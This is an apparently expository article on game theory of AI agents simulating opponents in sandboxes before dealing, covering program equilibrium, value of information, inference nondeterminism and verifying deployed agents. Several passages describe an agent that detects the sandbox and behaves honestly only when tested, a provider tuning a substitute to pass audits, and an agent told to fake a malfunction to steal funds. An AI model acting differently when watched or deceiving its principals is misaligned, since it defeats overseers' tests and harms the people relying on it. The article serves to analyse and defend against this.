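# Simulating an opponent's neural policy in a sandbox before deciding to cooperate

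## What the procedure is and what it assumes

Game theorists have studied a procedure in which one software agent simulates another before deciding whether to cooperate. The agent obtains a copy of the other, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment in which the copy's actions have no direct outside effect), and cooperates with the original only if the copy cooperated. People cannot do this to one another, but the procedure suits AI agents that make deals for a person or a firm, because anyone who holds a piece of software can copy it and run it as often as they like.

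*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simple example. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI agent to manage the money. If the agent does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the agent to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000, and because the deal is a one-off, Alice couldn't punish this later. Without more information, Alice turns down the deal, and she and Bobble each forgo $25,000. So Bobble gives Alice enough of the agent's code to run it in a sandbox first. If the copy behaves honestly, Alice accepts the deal.

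Alice is the simulator, and Bobble's agent is the simulated agent. Each trial of the copy is a sandbox run, and the real encounter is the one with actual money in it. Most of the theory concerns simulated agents that are ordinary hand-written programs. The harder case is a neural policy, meaning a trained network that maps an agent's observations to probabilities over its actions. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the network's weights together with the prompt, tools, memory and sampling settings, because changing any of these can change what the agent does.

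### Why defection wins without simulation

Alice faces a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust and the other can then reward or exploit that trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and either can be exploited. A player does best by defecting against a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating with a defector.

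The version that makes for the easiest sums is the donation game. Each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these (first player's payoff first):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other player defects. Either way, defecting yields 1 more, which is the amount a player gives up to make the gift. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, even though both players would prefer the 2 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

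There is an old argument that rational players should cooperate anyway, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two players who reason alike will reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is better when both pick it. It is controversial whether similar reasoning is enough to justify cooperation, and the argument gives a player no way to find out whether the opponent reasons alike. Simulating the opponent is an attempt to test this instead of assuming it.

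### Programs that depend on other programs

The formal setting for such tests comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Players submit programs instead of actions, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by switching to a different one.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later writers call it CliqueBot, and versions of it go back to the 1980s. In the donation game, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a one-shot game.

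There are many other equilibria, including one in which both programs always defect. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the donation game, that minimum is 0. The theorem therefore also covers the case where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. It does not determine which equilibrium the players would reach.

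CliqueBot is also brittle in practice. A few extra spaces in the source code usually don't change what a program does, but they make the comparison fail. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine someone in a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. The two programs have the same purpose but defect against each other. A player could add a list of approved texts, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

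*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) uses a softer comparison, in which each agent sees only a noisy number for how different the two policies are and cooperates if that number is at or below a threshold. One of its examples is the donation game above with 1 added to every payoff, which makes no strategic difference. Suppose the number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and both players set a threshold of 1. Both then always cooperate. A player who drops to 0.9 cooperates 80% of the time and gains 0.2 by cooperating less, but loses 0.3 because the opponent now cooperates only 90% of the time. So neither player benefits from changing their threshold. This approach requires someone to supply a measure of difference that both sides can believe.

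The other approach is to examine what the opponent's program does, however it is written. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can find a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. As long as the system proves only true statements, no defector can exploit FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

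Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate. They can do so even if they were written in different programming languages.

Against a program that cooperates with everybody, FairBot cooperates and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore also define PrudentBot, which additionally requires a proof that the opponent defects against unconditional defectors. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

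No real program can search through proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies versions that consider only proofs up to a set length. It also puts the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Two programs with this limit cooperate if the limit is long enough. How long it must be is an open question, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit figure among the problems for mathematicians to solve.

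### Why nobody can simply read a network

Both methods have problems when the opponent is a neural policy. Text comparison can miss equivalent policies because very different lists of weights can describe the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list but not the function, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates. *Model Merging* (2026) counts these rearrangements as the product of the factorials of the layer widths. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each has about 13 trillion equivalent versions, and a CliqueBot would accept only one of them as a match. A language-model agent's policy also includes its prompt and memory, which will probably differ between any two firms that use the same model.

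In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) regard training a network to interpret an opponent's weights as computationally prohibitive and ill-defined, because the weights are an unstructured and non-unique description of behaviour. Size is also a problem. If two networks are to read each other, at least one must take in a network no smaller than itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Lin and colleagues instead have agents act through human-readable code, which a language model interprets. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already taken a similar approach in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). This may well be a good way to build agents that others can trust, but it replaces the neural policy, so it does not help Alice if Bobble's agent is a network.

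Proof works little better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report on the field's annual competition, shows roughly how much researchers can prove about networks. The largest network in the scored benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the task is to determine whether small changes to the pixels can change the label it assigns. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. The benchmark designed around them uses two vision models of under 80,000 parameters each, which its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. Proving that an agent will honour a deal involves a much vaguer property than a stable image label, and a much larger network. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

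Without a proof, the simulator might look for signs of bad intent inside the network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that its methods scale poorly. Training one kind of interpretable stand-in for a model of 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models remain out of reach. They also warn that failing to find a mechanism for deception in the parts examined does not rule one out elsewhere.

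The readings can also be unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active interpretable features in five small open models before and after rewording the input. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. After a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap in the worst layer was between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the model and the method. In one example, a synonym changed the reading of the word "culture" from "pathogen" to "workplace". Some of this instability may come from the model itself, because even one-word changes altered its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Still, an inspector who relied on the features could pass or fail the same request depending on its wording.

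### What running the opponent requires

To run a neural policy, the simulator needs a working copy and a computer that can execute it, but doesn't have to understand the weights. Cooper and colleagues count this as a main advantage of simulation over proof, along with its equal treatment of programs that behave the same but have different code.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is itself a proof, by computation, of what the program does. This proof covers only one input, whereas the competition's verifiers struggle because they try to cover every input in some range. If the policy outputs probabilities, a run establishes even less, because another run on the same input may produce a different result.

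If both players decide by simulating each other, the simulation never finishes, because each simulated player must in turn simulate the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes the ε-grounded FairBot, which ends this chain by sometimes cooperating without simulating.

Put together, the procedure looks like this:

1. Decide whether a simulation is worth its cost.
2. Obtain a copy of the opponent and check that it is the agent that will act in the real encounter.
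3. If the opponent may be simulating too, make sure that the nested simulations end.
4. Choose the number of sandbox runs and the share of them in which the copy must cooperate.
5. Check whether the copy can recognise the test, and make the sandbox resemble the real encounter as closely as possible.
6. Run the copy. Cooperate if it passes, and otherwise defect or decline the deal.

### The assumption that the simulated agent cannot tell

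Kovařík and colleagues simplify several of these steps by assumption. In their model, the simulation is perfectly reliable, only one side can simulate, and a single run reveals the exact action the opponent will take, even if the opponent chooses it at random. They also acknowledge that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. These gaps between the model and practice are serious, but a better copy, more runs or a contract might narrow them.

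Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulated agent "either does not learn whether it has been simulated or is unable to react". Even a perfect copy does not guarantee this. Write π(C | o) for the probability that a policy π cooperates when it observes o. An exact copy has the same π as the original, but the simulator measures π(C | o) for what the copy observes in the sandbox and needs its value for what the original observes in the real encounter. The two values are sure to match only if the observations are the same, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from, or if the policy does not react to the difference between them.

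This hardly comes up in the theory of program equilibrium, because a program's input is the opponent's text, perhaps with some random numbers, and the simulator can supply an input of exactly that form. A deployed AI agent may observe much more, such as dates, file names, the results of its tool calls or how quickly the other party replies, and any of these could differ between a sandbox and a real deal.

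If the assumption fails, the procedure can do worse than no test. A policy that cooperates whenever it detects a sandbox and defects otherwise will pass every run if its detection is good. In the donation game, it then gets 3 and the simulator gets −1, when the simulator could have had 0 by defecting without running the test. Extra runs do not help, because each produces the same misleading result. Kovařík and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their approach and expect it to grow as situations become more complicated and agents more capable. Researchers have since found that language models can often tell a test from real use.

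## Deciding whether a simulation is worth its cost

Even a test that no agent could recognise might not be worth its price. Alice would have to pay a programmer $7,000 to run Bobble's agent in a sandbox. She doesn't need the test if she is already confident that the agent is honest, in which case she can hand over her savings, or that it will steal, in which case she can refuse. The test can be worth paying for only if she is unsure.

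Kovařík and colleagues formalised this choice as a simulation game. They take an ordinary two-player game and give one player an extra action, which is to pay a fee k, learn exactly what the other player is going to do, and then make the best reply to it. The other player has to choose without knowing whether this will happen. Here is Alice's game in thousands of dollars, with her payoff first and k = 7:

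| | Bobble's agent cooperates | Bobble's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then makes the best reply | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If the copy cooperates, Alice accepts the deal and earns 25 minus the fee. If the copy defects, she declines and loses only the fee.

### Why Alice tests often but not always

If Alice always simulates and Bobble is always honest, their payoffs are 18 and 25, respectively. This outcome isn't stable, because when Bobble is always honest, Alice gains 7 by skipping the simulation. But if she always skips it, Bobble does better by stealing the 150.

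The equilibrium with testing is a mixture. Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. (The 7% could describe one company that randomises its instructions, or a market in which 7% of companies cheat.) Players only randomise in equilibrium if the options they mix pay them equally well, and this is easy to check:

- Alice expects 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 from trusting blindly.
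- She expects 0.93 × 18 − 0.07 × 7 = 16.25 from simulating.
- Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates.
- Bobble expects 1/6 × 150 + 5/6 × 0 = 25 from defecting.

Walking out would give Alice 0, so neither player can gain by switching. Compared with no deal, Alice is better off by $16,250 and Bobble by $25,000.

Alice still loses her savings in about one deal in 86, when she blindly trusts a dishonest agent. She also earns 8.75 less than the 25 she would make if she could rely on Bobble. Two-thirds of that shortfall is programmers' fees, and the rest comes from thefts and from deals she abandons after a bad test.

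### What the information is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as the simulator's expected payoff if it could see the other player's action before choosing, minus the best it can expect without seeing it. Write u(a, b) for the simulator's payoff when it plays a and the other plays b, and q(b) for the probability of b. The value is then

Σ q(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ q(b) · u(a, b),

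where each sum runs over the other player's actions and each maximum over the simulator's. In the left-hand term the simulator picks a separate reply to each b, and in the right-hand term it must pick one action for all of them. For Alice it works out as follows:

| Chance that Bobble's agent defects | Alice's best payoff without a test | Her payoff with a free test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
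| 0% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7% | 16.25 | 23.25 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 72% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is worth most at 20%, where Alice is equally willing to trust and to walk out. It is never worth more than 20, so at any higher fee she doesn't simulate, and the game is the same as it was without the option to simulate.

At a defection rate of 7%, the value of the test equals its fee. Alice would never buy the test if it were worth less than the fee, and she would always buy it if it were worth more. So in any simulation game, a player who simulates only some of the time must be facing an opponent whose behaviour makes the value of information equal to the fee.

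For any fee k between 0 and 20, Kovařík and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium, in which Bobble defects k% of the time and Alice simulates with probability 5/6. A lower fee doesn't make her simulate more often, because her simulation rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. If defecting were worth 300 to Bobble instead of 150, Alice would have to simulate with probability 11/12.

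They prove a general version of this. Any game has a finite number of fees at which the equilibria can change in kind. Between two such fees, the simulator's strategy can stay constant while the simulated player's changes linearly with the fee. In the trust game, a lower fee leads to more honesty. Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 1.25k, so she gains $1.25 for every dollar off the fee. When she simulates, one dollar of that gain comes from the fee itself and the rest from meeting fewer thieves. Bobble earns 25 at every fee in the range, so it benefits from a fee below 20 but has no direct reason to help lower it further.

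### The equilibrium without trust can survive

Giving Alice the option to simulate doesn't guarantee that she will use it. Suppose she is sure that Bobble's agent will steal. She would learn nothing new from a simulation, so she neither simulates nor hires the agent, and Bobble has no reason to provide an honest one. This is still an equilibrium at any positive fee. With a fee of 7, it remains one even if Bobble is honest up to 28% of the time, because honest agents are then too rare to justify the fee. In general, an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium exactly when the fee is at least as high as the value of information in it.

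So Bobble can't fix the problem just by handing over its code, because Alice must also believe that the agent is probably honest. In theory, paying Alice to simulate would remove the bad equilibrium, since she would then always simulate. But Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that a real simulation could cost its user nothing. Alice could always put less effort into the analysis and keep some of the subsidy, however large it was.

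### When both sides gain

Games with other payoffs can have a good equilibrium too. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one where both players would always do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to the best single action for it to commit to before the simulator replies. In such a game, only a lack of trust keeps the players from the better outcome. The researchers prove that every such game with generic payoffs (roughly, payoffs without coincidental ties) has an equilibrium with simulation that both players strictly prefer to all the original ones, provided that the fee is low enough. The result can fail if the opponent randomises in a way that the simulator can't predict.

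In the donation game, which is not a generalised trust game, Alice's best reply is to defect whatever the simulation shows, so the information is worth nothing to her and the opponent gains nothing by cooperating. For simulation to support cooperation here, Alice must be bound to the rule "cooperate if the copy does". In program equilibrium, the rule is part of a program that the opponent can also read or run, so Alice can't secretly replace it with a greedier one. Kovařík and colleagues instead assume that the simulator always makes its best reply, and they acknowledge that this limits where their results apply.

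### When nobody pays to look

In equilibrium, testing is worthwhile because the opponent occasionally cheats. Economists had studied this problem before anyone applied it to AI agents. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, consider contests such as two pressure groups competing for a favourable law. One group spends first, and the other can pay to find out how much. Moving first is normally valuable because the rival reacts to it. In this model, the first group has exactly one most profitable amount to spend. The rival can work out this amount, so it never pays to look, however small the fee, and the first group gains nothing from moving first. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to standard models of firms that compete on price or output.

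Bobble, by contrast, has two distinct options, and Alice's mixture gives both the same expected payoff, so Bobble loses nothing by randomising. An agent that could choose its degree of honesty on a continuous scale might have a single best choice, and the equilibrium with testing could then disappear.

The problem arises only if the observer can predict everything. Morgan and Várdy also look at tournaments, in which the second player can pay to see the result of the first player's effort, such as the distance of a long jump. Luck affects the result, so seeing it is worth a small fee even when the effort is predictable, and the first player keeps the advantage of moving first. Tournaments may be the better comparison for a neural policy, because a company that trains a network doesn't fully control what the network will do. Alice could therefore have reason to simulate it even if she were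 certain of Bobble's intentions.

*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment also regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the observer choose how precise a signal to buy and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. This model is closer to a sandbox, where the simulator decides how thorough to be.

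### When simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, both players pick a whole number from 1 to N. The simulator wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and pays 1 if they don't. With N = 10 and random picks, the simulator loses 0.8 per round on average without simulation. If simulation takes little compute, the simulator can use it to win every round, so the other player has a strong reason not to hand over a copy of its policy.

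Simulation can also hurt the player who has the option to use it, as in what they call the commitment game. The simulator picks the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays Down. The simulator gets 2 and the column player gets 1. A low simulation fee adds another equilibrium, in which the column player mostly plays Right and relies on the simulator to react. The simulator's best reply to Right is Up, which gives it a payoff of 1. With a fee of 0.2, the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the column player chooses Right 90% of the time. The simulator then gets 0.9 and the column player gets 2.

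The simulator can't avoid the harm by choosing not to simulate, because Down has a low payoff against an opponent who usually plays Right. It would be better off if everyone knew it couldn't simulate. The old equilibrium still exists when simulation carries a positive fee, so the harm isn't certain, but that equilibrium disappears if someone subsidises the simulation.

Simulation can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on privacy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice invites Bob to join a startup that would earn them 100 each. Bob then keeps his share in an account with a four-letter password. Alice would get 200 if she guessed the password and stole his money, but a wrong guess sends her to jail, at a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, she doesn't try. But if simulating Bob costs her less than 100, she gains by using the simulation to learn his password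 and rob him. Bob foresees this and turns down the startup, so neither earns anything. A randomly generated password would protect him if simulation revealed only the probabilities of his choices.

Sometimes the best fee is neither very low nor very high. Suppose Bob can choose between the startup and a guessing game that is heavily stacked against Alice, with 150 at stake. If simulation is impossible, Bob prefers the guessing game and Alice walks out. If it is free, she would rob him in the startup, so Bob walks out. But at a fee of 101, simulating just to steal 100 isn't worth it, whereas protection against a loss of 150 can be. Alice then simulates a quarter of the time, Bob almost always chooses the startup, and they earn about 99 and 75. (By the example's payoffs, Bob picks the guessing game one time in 200. The paper prints 400, apparently a slip.)

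Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. But when simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly and the payoffs are generic, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table, so someone who can write down the payoffs can usually work out the answer.

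### What to ask before paying for a run

A simulation is worth paying for only if its result could change the user's decision. A user who will decline the deal anyway, or who has to accept it whatever the simulated copy does, has no reason to pay the fee. Neither does a user who would exploit the opponent whether it is cooperative or hostile.

Repeated tests before deployment can both find bad agents and deter people from sending them, according to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which models an agent that a tester deploys only if it behaves well in every simulation. If Alice is picking from a fixed population of agents, she only needs the table of values above, which shows that a fee of 7 is worth paying if between 7% and 72% of them would steal. Deterrence works only if Bobble expects the test before it decides what to send, so a secret test can catch a thief but has no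 deterrent effect.

The value of simulating depends partly on whether the simulator can commit to a testing policy. If Alice could commit to testing slightly more than five-sixths of the time, and Bobble believed her, Bobble would do best by always being honest. Alice's expected payoff would rise from 16.25 to about 19.2, even though she would test hardly more often than before. A firm that makes many similar deals might be able to make this kind of commitment by using random checks that an outsider audits.

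Whether to simulate also depends on what else the copy would reveal and whether its owner would still want to deal. An agent may contain passwords, trade secrets or the highest price its owner would pay. If the simulator could profit from these, both parties may be better off with restricted access or a higher fee. The opponent might also be able to take advantage of knowing that it will probably be observed, as in the commitment game.

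Finally, a run reveals less about the real encounter, and so is worth less than these calculations suggest, if the agent randomises or can detect the simulation. It may be worth nothing if the simulated policy is not the one that will act.

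## Getting a copy to run, and checking that it is the agent that will act

Suppose Bobble sends Alice a file with its agent's network weights. She still can't predict what the agent will do with her savings, because she lacks the rest of its policy, which includes the prompt, tools, memory and sampling settings. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) adds a deployed system's retrieved documents, safety filters, serving software and hardware to this list.

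A single difference between the copy and the agent that acts can make the test worthless. Suppose the copy runs with the instruction "complete the client's deal as agreed" and is honest in 98% of sandbox runs. Accepting the deal is then worth 0.98 × 25 − 0.02 × 100 = 22.5 to Alice, in thousands of dollars. Before the real deal, Bobble adds the line "if the client has no legal recourse, put Bobble's interests first", and the honesty rate drops to 40%. Now accepting is worth 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 100 = −50, although the weights are the ones she tested. Switching to a later checkpoint (a version of the network after more training) could also lower the honesty rate, even with the prompt unchanged. More sandbox runs of the original copy would only make Alice surer of the 98%, when she now needs the honesty rate of the changed agent.

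This can happen without any bad intent. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days, all under the same model name. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and recorded 69,600 "system fingerprints", OpenAI's codes for the configuration behind each reply. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never covered more than 18.8% of a name's replies. This was true even of dated names, which users generally take to mean a frozen version. A new code may reflect only a change of hardware or software that leaves behaviour the same, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes cover. But a model's name is not enough to establish that Alice is dealing with the agent she tested.

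### Who runs the copy

Bobble can give Alice more or less access, and what she learns from a test depends on this:

| Access | What the simulator can learn | What the owner exposes |
|---|---|---|
| All the files | Behaviour in any situation, as often as it likes, plus the network's internals | Weights, prompts and any secrets in them |
| A frozen copy on the owner's servers | Behaviour in situations it chooses, from a fixed starting point | Behaviour only, but the owner can watch the tests |
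| Queries to the live service | Individual replies from a configuration that may change | Behaviour only |
| A third party that runs both agents | Whatever result the parties agree to release | Files to the third party, and only the result to the other side |

With all the files, Alice can also control the copy's randomness. When a model picks words at random, the software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If Alice knows the seed and the inputs that the real agent will use, she can learn its exact action (pure-strategy simulation). Without the seed, she can only estimate the probabilities of its actions (mixed-strategy simulation). Bobble can therefore hand over a perfect copy and still keep its agent's random choices private by withholding the seed. But it would be giving away a valuable product, and Alice could search the copy for inputs that trick the original.

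Keeping a frozen copy on Bobble's servers avoids this, but it lets Bobble see how Alice tests. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that learns a tester's questions and tunes a new configuration to answer them as the old one did, so the tester can't detect the change however many of those questions she asks.

A trusted third party can solve both problems in simple settings. In an example from *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each sends her a program that decides the amount. She runs the simulations and then pays out what the programs choose in the final, real round. Because Cecile runs both the test and the real decision, neither player can swap programs in between. The programs are also easier to simulate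 because they receive only numbers. If they had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might one day let the players run the simulation jointly without Cecile, so that nobody learns anything if one of them deviates, but they leave this to future work.

### Why the same agent can give different answers

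Two runs may differ even with identical files and inputs. One reason is deliberate randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. But answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word).

The root cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order varies mainly because of other users' traffic, not because a chip's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, as many people assumed. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. But servers process requests in batches, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic,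 called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so Alice's request can get slightly different arithmetic at noon and at midnight.

The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the answers can become very different. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites gaps of up to 70% in task scores between the best and worst of several supposedly identical runs. A simulator may therefore still have to treat an agent at temperature zero as a random policy.

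As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers on standard software and a single answer with the new kernels. But the new kernels are slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version cut throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 61.5%. The developers of the serving program SGLang adopted the kernels in the same month they were proposed and reduced the loss to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The loss can still be high in a busy system. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut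 throughput by 56%.

Later systems are faster. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to one fixed size, so the ordinary kernels always do the same arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% more throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. Their guarantee depends on using the same hardware, software and number format, but Alice's computer may well differ from Bobble's servers in all three.

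The deterministic modes of popular software can also still produce different results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server split up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier results, then compared the models' raw token scores bit by bit. They tested four deterministic set-ups of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. Three passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category of test with Gemma 3 4B. Their own engine, Vosti, has machine-checked proofs that it is deterministic and passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones.

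So if Alice and Bobble agree on an engine and hardware, they can now get exactly repeatable runs, though the runs are somewhat slower. Otherwise, any check that the right agent acted has to allow for harmless numerical noise.

### Tying the tested agent to the acting one

The easiest safeguard is a hash commitment. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Bobble publishes the hash of the whole package (weights, prompt, code, settings and starting memory), and Alice checks that the package she tests matches it. Bobble then can't claim in a later dispute that it committed to a different agent. But the hash doesn't show which files Bobble's server loaded for the actual deal.

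Trusted hardware can supply that link. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that outside software cannot tamper with. In the scheme that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the provider loads the weights and configuration into this environment, and the hardware issues a report that ties a signing key to exactly that set-up. Each output then carries a signature from that key. Alice could arrange for her bank to accept only instructions with a valid signature, so that a substitute agent could not move her money. The scheme requires Bobble's cooperation, and it fails if Bobble controls the whole attestation system. Ristea and Mavroudis note that commercial AI services don't yet have the key management it would need. The signature covers only what is inside the protected environment, so an outside tool or database could still change.

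Cryptographic proofs of inference don't depend on special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular network produced an output without revealing the weights, but producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) quotes figures for a system called zkLLM, which needed 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. Checking a proof can be fast. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer and can verify 12 layers in about 22 milliseconds. Producing the proofs still takes most of the computation, although many machines can share the work.

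Checking only a sample of the computation takes less work. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to the value of every neuron before it knows which ones the client will inspect. The client picks a random output neuron and checks that its value aⱼ equals φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where the aᵢ are the values of the neurons feeding into it, the wᵢⱼ are the true model's weights and φ is a fixed function. The client then moves to one of those feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

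This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives the client a weaker guarantee, that it can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the right one. All the attacks that Anchuri and colleagues tried failed, but they haven't proved that every attack would. Bobble might also train a version that differs from the original only in deals like Alice's, and it isn't clear that the protocol would detect this. The checks also reveal some of the network's internal values. With any of these proofs, the parties must fix the prompt as well as the weights, because otherwise Bobble could run the right network with different instructions and still produce a valid proof.

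If Alice has kept her copy, she can instead check the real transcript by replaying it. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a shared seed. Their sampler adds seeded random noise to the score of each possible token and picks the highest total, so Alice's copy should pick the same token as Bobble's server at nearly every step. In their experiments more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, despite the numerical noise. After 300 tokens the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits.

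Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with methods that compare a network's internal activations. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the right model over it and submit genuine activations, which would show only that the model had processed the text. A shared seed prevents this, provided that the parties fix it before the deal. Otherwise, Bobble could search for a seed that gives the answer it wants. A replay also happens afterwards, so it protects Alice only if someone holds the money until she has finished checking.

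### Testing an endpoint from the outside

Sometimes the simulator sees only the replies of a live service. If it has the weights of the model the service is supposed to be running, it can test statistically whether that model wrote the replies. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) feeds each reply to the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are compared with what the model would expect of its own text. An honest provider may use an unusual temperature or other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first fits a single temperature to the whole batch of replies. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Too many of these suggest that another model wrote some of the replies.

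An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and at most about eight minutes on one GPU. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When 10% of replies came from a different model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One endpoint adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

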